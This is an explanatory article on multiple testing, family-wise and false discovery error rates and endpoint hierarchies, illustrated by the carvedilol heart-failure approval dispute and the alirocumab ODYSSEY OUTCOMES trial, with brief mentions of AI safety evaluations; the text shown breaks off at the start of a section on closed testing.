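# Multiple testing and endpoint hierarchies in drug trials and AI safety evaluations

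## Why many tests behind one decision change the chance of error

Multiple testing, which statisticians also call multiplicity, means running several statistical tests to reach a single conclusion. Each test has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. How those chances combine depends on the number of tests, how correlated their results are and, above all, the rule that turns the results into a decision. Drug regulators have worked on the problem for decades because a trial usually measures many outcomes, and a company could otherwise base its claim on whichever one happened to look good. Toxicologists and groundwater monitors face the same problem, as do AI developers, who may run dozens or hundreds of tasks on a model before deciding whether it is dangerous.

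### One test

Suppose twenty patients treat one migraine attack with a new pill and another with a placebo, in random order and without knowing which is which. Each then names the treatment that worked better, and sixteen choose the pill. The *null hypothesis* is the statement a test assumes until there is strong enough evidence against it. Here, it is that the pill does nothing, so each patient's choice amounts to a coin toss. Twenty coin tosses produce sixteen or more heads about 0.6% of the time. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

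The researchers must say beforehand how small a p-value will convince them. That threshold is the *significance level*, or alpha, the highest chance they accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the usual alpha as 2.5% for a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. The more familiar 5% is for two-sided tests, which look for a difference in either direction, and it leaves about the same 2.5% on the side of benefit. With twenty patients, an alpha of 2.5% requires a result of at least fifteen, because coin tosses reach fifteen or more 2.1% of the time but fourteen or more 5.8% of the time.

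If a useless pill reaches fifteen by luck, the researchers reject a true null hypothesis, which is a Type I error. If a good pill falls short of fifteen, they fail to reject a false one, which is a Type II error. *Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. If four patients in five really do better on the pill, fifteen or more of the twenty will choose it 80% of the time, so the trial has 80% power to detect an effect of that size and a 20% chance of missing it. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not show that it is true, because the trial may have been too small to detect the effect.

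### Several tests

Now let the researchers test pain, nausea, sensitivity to light and so on, and let them announce that the pill works if any one test succeeds. For a useless pill, each test correctly comes out negative with probability 1 − alpha. If the tests are independent, all m of them come out negative with probability (1 − alpha)^m, and the chance of at least one false rejection is

1 − (1 − alpha)^m

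The *family-wise error rate* is the chance that at least one of several tests gives a false positive. With a one-sided alpha of 2.5% for each test, the FDA puts it at about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. The same formula, 1 − 0.975ⁿ for n independent tests, gives 40% for twenty tests and 92% for a hundred.

European regulators describe the danger in the same way. The EMEA, now the European Medicines Agency (EMA), wrote in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) that the usual concern is that companies will make unsubstantiated claims of effectiveness. In its 2017 draft of a successor, the agency put the chance of at least one false positive across five subgroups at 12%. The European drug industry's federation replied in EFPIA's *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017) that this figure holds only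 if the drug has no effect in any of the five. That is correct, and the same condition applies to the whole formula, because when some effects are real, there are fewer true null hypotheses to reject by mistake. Regulators still want the limit to hold regardless of which endpoints, or how many, the drug has no effect on.

Real tests are seldom independent. Pain and nausea tend to go together in the same patient, so if a chance selection of patients makes the pill look good on one, it will often make it look good on the other. If two tests always agreed, the second would add no new chance of error and the family-wise rate would stay at alpha. Huque and Röhmel (2010) write in *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials*, a chapter on the regulatory view, that the inflation is usually largest for independent tests and relatively small for highly correlated ones.

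Correlation does not change the average number of false rejections, though. Ten tests of a useless drug at 2.5% yield an average of 0.25 false rejections per trial, whether or not the tests are correlated. Correlation bunches the false rejections, so fewer trials contain any, but those that do tend to contain several. Whatever the correlation, the family-wise rate cannot exceed m times alpha, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, uses this bound and divides alpha by the number of tests.

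### Any error, or a share of errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false rejection, so it does not distinguish between one false rejection and ten. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* instead. This is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of null hypotheses rejected and V is the number of those rejections that are false. The ratio is taken as zero when R is zero. If a laboratory screens a thousand compounds and makes a hundred rejections, five of them false, the false share is only 5%, although the laboratory has made at least one error. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is equal or lower, so limiting it instead of the family-wise rate can give the tests more power.

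The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m p-values with (i/m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. The researcher finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg applied it to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, which had compared the groups on 15 cardiac and other events. Bonferroni's correction at 5% sets the threshold for each comparison at 0.0033. Three results meet it, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding, but the result on deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095, does not. The new procedure limits a different kind of error, and its threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 4/15 of 5%, or 0.013, so the reduction in deaths counts as statistically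 significant.

The argument for the looser standard is that a conclusion such as "this treatment is better overall" can still be true despite a mistake about one of its components. But Benjamini and Hochberg also say that controlling the family-wise rate matters when one false rejection is likely to make the conclusion itself false. A rule that acts on a single rejection meets that condition.

Some statisticians think researchers correct for multiple testing too readily. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a joint claim about a set of hypotheses calls for a smaller alpha, while separate claims about each hypothesis do not, even when they come from the same data. Parker and Weir (2020), in *Non-adjustment for multiple testing in multi-arm trials of distinct treatments*, would by default make no correction in simple trials that compare several different treatments.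 These objections are strong when each test addresses a separate question, but much weaker when many tests contribute to one verdict, because the verdict is then a joint claim. They do show that researchers need to specify which decision the tests serve before choosing how to correct.

### Three classes of endpoint

An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial measures: deaths, strokes, hours without pain. The FDA sorts endpoints into three classes.

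- *Primary* endpoints are the basis for concluding that the trial met its objective.
- *Secondary* endpoints may support a further claim, and sponsors (the companies or institutions behind a trial) can formally test them once the primary result has succeeded. In a multiple sclerosis trial the primary endpoint might be the relapse rate and a secondary one disability.
- *Exploratory* endpoints are all the rest. They generate ideas and support no firm claim, so they need no correction.

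The ranking of endpoints depends on more than their importance. In some cancer trials, progression-free survival is the primary endpoint and overall survival is secondary, because an effect on progression shows earlier and treatments patients receive afterwards can make the effect on overall survival harder to detect.

The FDA wants sponsors to specify all primary and secondary endpoints, and every analysis that will test them, in advance. Sponsors should not change the plan after they have learned which patients received the drug (unmasking) and run the analyses. The formula above shows why, since a correction for m tests needs a value for m. An analyst who chooses a test after seeing the results has in effect run every test he or she considered and passed over. Huque and Röhmel imagine an honest investigator who runs 20 analyses in search of a p-value of 5% or less, and the chance of a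 false rejection could be as high as 64%. Even that is a favourable case because the count is honest, and outsiders can rarely be sure how many analyses came before the reported one.

Regulators differ on which endpoints need correction for multiple testing. EFPIA noted in 2017 that the FDA seemed to want it for all secondary endpoints in its draft, while European regulators asked for it in theirs only where a sponsor meant to draw a firm conclusion.

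### Any success, or every success

The FDA's figures of 5%, 7% and 22% apply when one success is enough. That rule is sometimes right, as with a burn treatment, where the FDA would count either faster wound closure or less scarring as a worthwhile benefit. But a useless treatment then has two chances to succeed by luck, so the sponsor has to divide alpha between the two endpoints.

Dividing alpha among several tests reduces the power of each one. In the migraine example, halving alpha to 1.25% raises the threshold from fifteen patients to sixteen and lowers power against the same effect from 80% to 63%. Dividing alpha by ten raises the threshold to seventeen and lowers power to 41%. Procedures such as Holm's, or the ordered testing used in the alirocumab trial, recover part of the lost power.

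For migraine itself, one approach that the FDA describes uses the opposite rule. The drug counts as effective only if more patients are free of pain two hours after the dose and more are also free of whichever other symptom bothers them most. The FDA calls such endpoints co-primary. Here false claims do not multiply. The worst case is a pill that truly relieves pain and does nothing for the other symptom. It will pass the pain test almost every time, but it still has to pass the other test by luck, and the chance of that is at most alpha. Adding a third or a tenth required test cannot raise it. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, and each component can keep the full alpha. (The formal argument comes with the heart-rhythm and gene-damage tests.)

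Requiring success on every endpoint lowers the chance that an effective drug passes. With 80% power on each independent test, the chance of succeeding on both of two tests is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance of succeeding on all of ten is 11%. The FDA suggests planning for about 90% power on each of two endpoints to keep the joint power at 80% or above, which means recruiting more patients. Huque and Röhmel calculated the sample sizes needed for 80% overall power when each effect is a quarter of a standard deviation. One endpoint needs 252 patients per arm, and four independent endpoints need 407. If the four correlate at 0.8, the requirement falls to 332, because a trial that succeeds on one endpoint tends to succeed on the rest.

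The FDA does not accept relaxing alpha to 6% or 7% on each co-primary endpoint to recover lost power, though people have suggested it. The drug would not count as effective without an effect on every one of these endpoints, so weak evidence on any of them undermines the claim that it works.

A trial can also merge its outcomes into one *composite endpoint*, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death, and run a single test. This removes the multiplicity, and the larger number of events raises power. But the combined result can hide differences between the components. In the RENAAL kidney trial, 52% of the first events in the composite were doublings of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. The FDA warns that a favourable overall result may come mainly from the least important component, and that a more important one may even have worsened.

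### When the null hypothesis is "dangerous"

In the examples so far, rejecting the null hypothesis has favored the drug. In safety testing, a rejection may be a good or bad result, depending on how the tester states the null hypothesis.

Suppose 1% of untreated patients suffer a certain liver injury, regulators would find a rate of 3% unacceptable, and a sponsor gives the drug to 300 people. The tester could choose either "safe" (the rate is still 1%) or "dangerous" (the rate is 3% or more) as the null hypothesis. With alpha at 2.5%, rejecting "safe" takes at least eight injuries, and rejecting "dangerous" takes three or fewer. If five patients are injured, neither null hypothesis would be rejected, so the same data would lead a tester to clear the drug after starting from "safe" but flag it after starting from "dangerous".

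| Null hypothesis | Rejected by | Chance of flagging a safe drug (true rate 1%) | Chance of clearing a dangerous drug (true rate 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 8 or more injuries | 1% | 32% |
| "Dangerous" | 3 or fewer injuries | 35% | 2% |

A "false positive", in the sense of a false rejection, is a safe drug flagged as dangerous if the null hypothesis is "safe", but a dangerous drug cleared as safe if the null hypothesis is "dangerous". The term is therefore ambiguous unless the null hypothesis is stated. From here on, a *false alarm* is a safe product or model flagged as dangerous, and a *missed danger* is a dangerous one cleared as safe, whatever the null hypothesis. Alpha limits false alarms when the null hypothesis is "safe" and missed dangers when it is "dangerous". It does not limit the other error, which only more data or a better test can reduce without raising the first.

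Suppose the sponsor checks ten organs in this way, with "safe" as the null hypothesis for each, and corrects for multiplicity by dividing alpha by ten. The number of injuries needed to flag an organ as unsafe rises from eight to ten. This makes false alarms rarer, but it raises the chance of missing a danger to any given organ from 32% to 59%.

The FDA's edition of the international guidance E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), allows corrections in safety testing but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern". When the null hypothesis is that the drug is safe, a Type II error is a missed danger. The European draft of 2017 was blunter, and Benda's slides on it, *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (2017), repeated that correcting many tests is "counterproductive" when they serve to flag possible risks. EFPIA objected that false alarms also do harm, since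 they can block a useful drug, and proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. The drug companies it represents have an interest in fewer flags, but Huque and Röhmel, one of them an FDA statistician writing in a personal capacity, had already pointed to the same compromise for common side effects, where a reviewer can accept some wrong flags if they are a small part of the total.

In that argument, the null hypothesis is "safe". If the null hypothesis for each of the ten organs is instead "dangerous", the sponsor has to reject all ten before calling the drug safe. Every test then keeps its full alpha, and the chance of clearing a drug that raises any one injury rate to 3% is at most 2%. But a drug that is safe for every organ passes each test only 65% of the time, so if the tests are independent, it passes all ten in about one of every eighty trials.

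## The carvedilol trials: fewer deaths in a programme that missed its primary endpoints

In 1996 the FDA had to decide whether to approve SmithKline Beecham's drug carvedilol (Coreg) for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to supply the body. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a drug that dampens the effect of adrenaline on the heart, and the FDA had already approved it for high blood pressure. In heart failure it had failed most of its planned tests but appeared to cut deaths by 65%, an effect its developers had not set out to test. The decision took two committee meetings, and statisticians were still arguing about it years later.

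### Five trials and an unplanned result

Four American trials enrolled 1,094 patients in total, and a fifth trial ran in Australia and New Zealand. An exercise test determined which American trial each patient joined. John Wilson, a cardiologist at one of the American centres, said in Relias Media's *Carvedilol, what is it?* that the trials were meant to test whether the drug made patients feel better, not whether they lived longer. The primary endpoints listed in *Coreg Prescribing Information*, the official label for doctors, reflect that aim.

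| Trial | Patients | Primary endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, mild heart failure | 366 | Progression: cardiovascular death, cardiovascular hospital admission or a sustained increase in heart-failure medicines | 48% lower, p = 0.008 |
| US, moderate to severe (PRECISE) | 278 | Exercise tolerance | No significant effect |
| US, comparison of three doses | 345 | Exercise tolerance | No significant effect |
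| US, severe | 105 | Quality of life | No effect |
| Australia and New Zealand | 415 | Exercise tolerance | No significant effect |

Only the trial in mild heart failure met its primary endpoint. Its p-value of 0.008 was below 0.01, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests, so luck across five trials does not easily explain the result. Some of the other trials had encouraging results on endpoints other than the primary one. In PRECISE, 19.6% of patients on carvedilol had a major fatal or nonfatal event, compared with 31.0% on placebo, although deaths alone did not differ significantly (American College of Cardiology, 2010).

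None of the five trials had death as a specified endpoint, but an independent monitoring board counted deaths, as such boards routinely do, in case the drug was killing people. It found fewer deaths on carvedilol than on placebo and recommended stopping the American trials early. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (Packer, Bristow and colleagues, 1996) combined the four American trials and reported 31 deaths among 398 patients on placebo (7.8%) and 22 among 696 on carvedilol (3.2%), a 65% reduction in risk (95% confidence interval 39% to 80%, p < 0.001). Hospital admissions for cardiovascular reasons were also lower on carvedilol, at 14.1% compared with 19.6% on placebo, though the evidence for this difference was much weaker (p = 0.036).

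The trial that compared doses added some support for a reduction in deaths. Over six months, 15.5% of its placebo patients died, against 6.0%, 6.7% and 1.1% of those taking increasing doses of carvedilol. But only two of the four American trials showed a nominally significant reduction in deaths when analysed separately. A *nominal* p-value does not account for the other tests or for what the investigators had planned.

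Later summaries do not always report the planned endpoints correctly. The American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Carvedilol on Morbidity and Mortality* (2010) lists total mortality as a primary endpoint of the American programme, which contradicts the label. A reader who relied on that summary would think the reduction in deaths met a primary endpoint and would see no reason to dispute it.

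### Two votes

The FDA's advisory committee on heart and kidney drugs first considered the application on 2 May 1996. SmithKline Beecham sought a broad claim that carvedilol improved symptoms and well-being and reduced illness and death. The committee voted 4–2 against.

Reports differ on the reason for the vote. The Pharma Letter's *SB Fails To Get CHF Backing For Carvedilol* (1996) attributed it to a lack of confirmation for the one trial that had shown slower progression. Grimond (1996), in *SmithKline drug setback*, reported that the committee thought six-month trials were too short to establish that the drug worked. According to Relias Media, the finding on deaths was striking but the numbers were too small. These reasons are compatible, and all of them amount to a request for more data. They also fit the FDA's usual practice of looking for two successful trials of a new use. Kennedy-Shaffer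 (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, traces the agency's reliance on significance tests as evidence of efficacy back more than half a century.

Packer and colleagues published the mortality result three weeks after the vote. The committee met again on 27 February 1997 and this time voted 8–2 in favour, as BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997) reported. By then it had the results from Australia and New Zealand and new analyses of the American data. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* adds that the second committee had more clinicians, while the first had many statisticians.

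The new trial offered only partial confirmation. *More News on Carvedilol* (Abrams, 1997) reports that the drug did not improve exercise time or symptoms, but that it reduced the combined risk of death or hospital admission by 26%. Deaths and admissions considered separately showed only a trend. The trial's investigators thought that too few patients worldwide had taken carvedilol for doctors to recommend it widely, and they called for larger survival trials.

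The FDA approved the drug for mild or moderate heart failure in May 1997. According to The Pharma Letter's *FDA clears SB's carvedilol for CHF*, the agency allowed a claim that carvedilol slows progression of the disease, as shown by cardiovascular deaths, cardiovascular admissions or changes to other heart-failure medicines. That claim repeats, almost word for word, the primary endpoint of the one trial that had succeeded. The lower number of deaths probably helped change the committee's mind, but the company did not get a separate claim that the drug prolongs life.

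### What a failed primary endpoint leaves over

The dispute moved into the journals while the application was still pending. In October 1996 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed an exchange of letters, *Carvedilol in patients with chronic heart failure* (Moyé, Abernethy and colleagues, 1996), with Packer among the correspondents. Lemuel Moyé, a biostatistician, became the best-known critic of the mortality claim. He and Lloyd Fisher, also a biostatistician, who took the opposing side, later wrote a joint introduction to their debate, *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moyé, 1999).

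Moyé argues that a trial has a fixed amount of alpha, the accepted chance of a false positive. Sensible Medicine compares it to a single glassful, which is used first for the primary endpoint. If investigators allocate the whole 5% to exercise tolerance and that test fails, they have no alpha left for testing deaths. Robert O'Neill, who led the FDA's biostatisticians, took the same position in a 1997 article whose title states that secondary endpoints cannot be validly analysed unless the primary one is clearly significant. By that standard, the case for analysing deaths in the carvedilol trials was weaker still, because death was not a secondary endpoint either.

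The budget depends on the formula for several tests, which requires the number of tests, m. That number is unknown here because nobody wrote down which outcomes besides exercise tolerance would have counted as a success. The published p-value for deaths does not account for the other chances the programme had to succeed.

Sensible Medicine goes further and says that the finding was therefore "highly likely to be a false positive". That does not follow, because an uncontrolled error rate lacks the usual guaranteed limit but may still be low. How high it was here depends on how many other outcomes the investigators might have singled out and how extreme the result was.

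The formal objection can look weak, because a small change to the plan would have removed it. Suppose the investigators had written beforehand that they would test exercise tolerance at 4.9% and deaths at 0.1%. The two add up to 5%, so the family-wise error rate would have stayed within the usual limit, with almost no loss of power to detect an effect on exercise. A simple comparison of 31 deaths in 398 patients with 22 in 696 gives a p-value of about 0.0006, so the claim about deaths would have met the 0.1% threshold. Moyé can fairly reply that investigators should specify such a test in advance because doing so takes so little effort, but the patients, the drug and the deaths would have been the same either way.

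### The weight of 53 deaths

Fisher argued that a large effect on death cannot be ignored just because nobody had planned to test it. Two features of the data support him. Death is the outcome that matters most to patients and takes the least judgment to count, so an investigator who points to it after the fact has not picked it out of dozens of obscure measurements. The p-value, 0.0006, was also small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about eighty endpoints.

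The early stop weakens this considerably. When a monitoring board looks at the deaths repeatedly and recommends stopping if the gap is wide, each look is another chance for a wide gap to appear by luck. In COPERNICUS, a later carvedilol trial, correcting for repeated looks raised the p-value for deaths roughly tenfold, from 0.00013 to 0.0014. The American programme had a different schedule, so the same factor may not apply, but a tenfold rise there would turn 0.0006 into 0.006, which would survive a correction for eight endpoints rather than eighty.

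The reported 65% reduction was also almost certainly too high. With 31 deaths on placebo, a simple comparison reaches a p-value of 0.001 only if 23 or fewer patients die on carvedilol, a reduction of about 58% in the death rate. If the drug's true effect was to cut deaths by a third, a programme of this size could reach that p-value only if its result overstated the effect. It is therefore reasonable to think that carvedilol probably saved lives, but fewer than the published figure implies.

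### Rothman's case against any correction

Moyé and Fisher disagreed about how large the penalty for an unplanned test should be. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman had argued in 1990 that there should be none. In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, he objected to the assumption behind the corrections, that chance is the default explanation for everything in a set of data. He argued that scientists investigate nature because they expect to find regularities in it. A correction protects them from some false leads, but only by making them miss real ones. It also makes the evidence for one association depend on how many others the researcher examined, which Rothman saw no reason to accept.

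A comment below Sensible Medicine's article illustrates this view with an analogy. If the police clear one suspect and arrest another, they do not discount the second suspect's fingerprints because there was an earlier suspect. On this view, the failed treadmill test likewise has no bearing on the evidence about deaths.

The comparison works when the police have an independent reason to suspect the second person. It fails if they ran a smudged print against a million records and arrested the closest match, because a search that large will find an innocent person whose print is a close match. Another comment on the same page makes the point with carvedilol's numbers. Suppose the trial had compared a blue placebo with a red placebo, and 7.8% of patients had died on the blue pill and about 3% on the red. Nobody would start prescribing the red pill, even though the data are virtually the same,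 because the effect was less plausible to begin with.

Sander Greenland and James Robins used that idea in a 1991 reply to Rothman, *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful*, which did not defend Bonferroni. When researchers estimate many similar effects, chance tends to inflate the largest estimates most, so they can improve the estimates by moving each one part of the way towards the group average. They can then still pursue a promising result, but with a smaller estimate of its effect. This suits the carvedilol deaths better than either taking the p-value at face value or giving none, but someone still has to decide which other drugs or outcomes belong in the group.

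Rothman's case is also strongest in exploratory research, where a false lead just leads to another study. False leads do more harm in drug approval than in epidemiology, because an FDA approval sends a drug to patients and companies will run whatever analysis the agency will accept.

### What later trials found

COPERNICUS tested the claim directly, with death from any cause as its primary endpoint. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Copernicus Trial Shows Major Mortality Reduction With Carvedilol In Advanced Heart Failure* reports that the trial began in October 1997 and enrolled 2,289 patients with severe heart failure at 334 centres. *Effect of carvedilol on survival in severe chronic heart failure* (2001) reports 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction in the risk of death (confidence interval 19% to 48%). This trial also stopped early, but its investigators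 had planned for that and adjusted the p-value.

Carvedilol saves lives, and Fisher's side was right about the drug. The reduction in deaths in COPERNICUS was about half of the original 65%. Its patients were sicker, which could account for some of the difference, but one would also expect an early result to shrink in later trials if it had to be large to attract notice.

If the placebo patients in COPERNICUS had died at the same rate as those on carvedilol, about 63 fewer of them would have died. The placebo group was defensible because the earlier trials had not settled whether the drug was safe in such severe disease, but requiring a second trial can still harm the patients who are given placebo.

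The conclusion drawn in 1996 could be true even if the inference behind it was unsound, just as winning at roulette does not show that the bet was a good one. Judging the reasoning requires applying it to every drug with a similar unplanned result, including those that later failed.

Several other heart failure drugs also appeared to reduce deaths in early trials. Abrams warned in 1997 that vesnarinone and flosequinan had looked life-saving in small early studies. In vesnarinone's first large trial, published in 1993, deaths fell by 62%, almost the same as for carvedilol. ELITE (1997) compared losartan with captopril, an established drug, in 722 older patients, with kidney function as the primary endpoint. Losartan was no better for the kidneys, but fewer patients died on it. Larger trials then retested vesnarinone and losartan.

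| Drug and comparison | Deaths in the first trial | Deaths in the larger retest |
|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol against placebo | 3.2% against 7.8% | 11.2% against 16.8% |
| Vesnarinone against placebo | 5.4% against 13.9% | 22.9% against 18.9% |
| Losartan against captopril | 4.8% against 8.7% | 17.7% against 15.9% |

The losartan retest, ELITE II, had 3,152 patients and found a small difference in favour of captopril that was compatible with chance. In the vesnarinone retest of 3,833 patients, the dose that had appeared to save lives in the first trial increased deaths. If the FDA had accepted that first trial's result, doctors would have been giving patients a harmful drug on evidence much like carvedilol's.

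A rule that took unplanned findings seriously only when the p-value was below 0.001 would have rejected the findings on deaths in ELITE (p = 0.035) and the first vesnarinone trial (p = 0.002), and kept the one for carvedilol. But it would also have kept a finding for amlodipine that a later trial did not confirm. *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (Packer, O'Connor and Ghali, 1996) reported on PRAISE, a trial of 1,153 patients that missed its primary endpoint. Among the patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, deaths were 46% lower on amlodipine, with a p-value below 0.001. PRAISE-2 retested the drug in about 1,650 such patients and found no benefit, with slightly more deaths on amlodipine than on placebo.

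We can't estimate from these examples how often unplanned findings fail, because people remember and cite the failures that suit an argument. But a rough calculation shows what the rate depends on. Suppose that of 100 heart-failure drugs, ten cut deaths by 35% and the rest do nothing, and that each is tested in a programme the size of carvedilol's. At the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, about 4.5 of the effective drugs and 2.25 of the useless ones will appear to save lives, so one such finding in three is false. At a threshold of 0.001, about 0.8 effective drugs and 0.045 useless ones will appear to save lives, so only about one finding in twenty is false. But if repeated looks and a free choice of outcome make false findings ten times as common, the number of useless drugs that appear to save lives rises to 0.45, and about one finding in three is again false.

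On these assumptions, Fisher was right to take the deaths seriously, and the first committee was right to want another trial. Much of their disagreement was about the factor of ten, which a written plan would have settled in advance. The assumed starting rate of one good drug in ten also matters, and can change as evidence accumulates.

CAPRICORN, a later trial, tested carvedilol in 1,959 patients who had recently had a heart attack. This time the investigators reserved some alpha for deaths, but they gave most of it to a combined endpoint of deaths and hospital admissions, which failed. Deaths fell from 15% to 12%, with a p-value of 0.03. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*, the investigators had set a threshold of 0.004 for deaths, so that result failed too. The FDA still approved a claim of fewer cardiovascular deaths in March 2003, after its advisers voted that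 the other carvedilol trials and experience with other beta-blockers supported it. The new label gave the p-value of 0.03 but not the threshold.

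## The alirocumab trial: how the order of endpoints decided what could be claimed

Unlike carvedilol's developers, alirocumab's had a written plan for claiming a reduction in deaths, and under that plan they could not claim a reduction that looked significant on its own. Alirocumab (Praluent), from Sanofi and Regeneron, is an injected antibody that lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL the liver can clear from the blood. The ODYSSEY OUTCOMES trial tested whether the drug also prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

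### The trial and its planned order

Schwartz and Steg (2018) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial enrolled 18,924 patients in 57 countries. All had been hospitalized one to twelve months earlier with a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain from a sudden shortage of blood to the heart), and their cholesterol was still above set limits despite intensive statin treatment. Half received alirocumab every two weeks and half a placebo. Median follow-up was 2.8 years.

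The primary endpoint was a composite of coronary death, nonfatal heart attack, ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) and hospital admission for unstable angina. The investigators planned for 1,613 patients to have such an event, which would give 90% power to detect a 15% reduction, and 1,955 did. Two planned interim analyses lowered the two-sided significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0498. The rate of events was 15% lower in the alirocumab group than in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.85), with a p-value of 0.0003, well below that threshold.

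That success allowed the investigators to test seven secondary endpoints, each at the full alpha, in an order they had set beforehand. *The ODYSSEY OUTCOMES Trial* (Schwartz, Szarek and colleagues, 2018), a set of conference slides, gives a p-value for every endpoint. The journal article has the same counts and hazard ratios, but it gives the three smallest p-values only as "<0.001" and omits those for the last two endpoints.

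| Order | Endpoint | Alirocumab | Placebo | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Composite described above | 903 (9.5%) | 1,052 (11.1%) | 0.0003 |
| 1 | Any coronary event | 1,199 (12.7%) | 1,349 (14.3%) | 0.001 |
| 2 | Major coronary event | 793 (8.4%) | 899 (9.5%) | 0.006 |
| 3 | Any cardiovascular event | 1,301 (13.7%) | 1,474 (15.6%) | 0.0003 |
| 4 | Death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke | 973 (10.3%) | 1,126 (11.9%) | 0.0003 |
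| 5 | Coronary death | 205 (2.2%) | 222 (2.3%) | 0.38 |
| 6 | Cardiovascular death | 240 (2.5%) | 271 (2.9%) | 0.15 |
| 7 | Death from any cause | 334 (3.5%) | 392 (4.1%) | 0.026 |

A "major coronary event" is a coronary death or a nonfatal heart attack. "Any coronary event" also includes hospital admissions for unstable angina and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

The first four secondary endpoints succeeded, but the fifth, coronary death, failed. Formal testing stopped there, which left the last two endpoints untested, including death from any cause. Alirocumab patients had 58 fewer deaths from any cause than placebo patients, and the p-value of 0.026 would have been low enough to claim a significant effect if this had been the trial's only test. The slides marked the p-value as nominal.

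### Three procedures that ignore the order

Some standard procedures ignore the order of the endpoints, so they can show whether the order alone prevented a claim about deaths. Below, a procedure *accepts* an endpoint if it rejects the null hypothesis that alirocumab has no effect on that endpoint. The calculations cover the seven secondary endpoints at a two-sided alpha of 0.05.

Bonferroni's correction gives each of the seven tests a threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071. The four endpoints that count events pass, since their largest p-value is 0.006, for major coronary events, and the three death endpoints fail. Researchers may also divide alpha unequally if they fix the shares beforehand. But death from any cause would need at least 0.026 to pass, more than half the total. Splitting the rest equally would leave 0.004 for each of the other six endpoints, so major coronary events would fail.

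Lemuel Moyé, the critic of the carvedilol claim, proposed a slightly more generous division in 2000, which the FDA describes in the appendix of methods to its 2022 guidance. The levels have to satisfy

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₘ) = 1 − α

For seven equal levels, this gives 0.0073 instead of 0.0071, which changes nothing here. It requires the endpoints to be independent or positively correlated, whereas Bonferroni's correction works for any correlation.

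Holm's and Hochberg's procedures both sort the p-values and compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, up to the largest with α. The last column below gives the thresholds of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for the false discovery rate.

| Endpoint | p | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cardiovascular event | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
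| Any coronary event | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| Major coronary event | 0.006 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| Death from any cause | 0.026 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.15 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| Coronary death | 0.38 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Under Holm's procedure, the researcher starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. Four endpoints pass before death from any cause fails, because its p-value of 0.026 is above 0.0167. Under Hochberg's, the researcher starts with the largest p-value and works down until one passes, then accepts that endpoint and all those with smaller p-values. Coronary death, cardiovascular death and death from any cause all fail, and major coronary events pass. Both procedures therefore accept the same four endpoints as Bonferroni's correction and the trial's own sequence.

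Hochberg's procedure accepts everything that Holm's does and sometimes more. If two endpoints have p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, Holm's procedure accepts neither, because 0.04 is above 0.025. Hochberg's accepts both, because the larger p-value is below 0.05.

That extra power requires an assumption about how the tests are correlated. With two tests of a useless drug, Hochberg's procedure makes a false rejection if at least one p-value is 0.025 or lower, or if both lie between 0.025 and 0.05. For independent tests, the probabilities are 4.9375% and 0.0625%, which add up to 5%. If the two p-values were never both below 0.025 but were sometimes both between 0.025 and 0.05, the first probability would rise to 5% and the second would push the total over the 5% limit. The FDA notes that the procedure usually holds the error rate for positively correlated endpoints but fails for some negatively correlated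 ones. The alirocumab endpoints share many of the same events, so positive correlation is a reasonable assumption.

Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the result for death from any cause would be significant, since its p-value of 0.026 is below the threshold of 0.0357. But that procedure controls only the false discovery rate, and the FDA wants control of the family-wise error rate. The result is not significant under procedures that provide that control and treat all seven endpoints alike, so the trial's ordering of endpoints was not the only obstacle to claiming it.

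### Closed testing and the reason Holm's procedure works

The *closed testing principle*, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, explains why researchers can relax the threshold after each success without making more errors.

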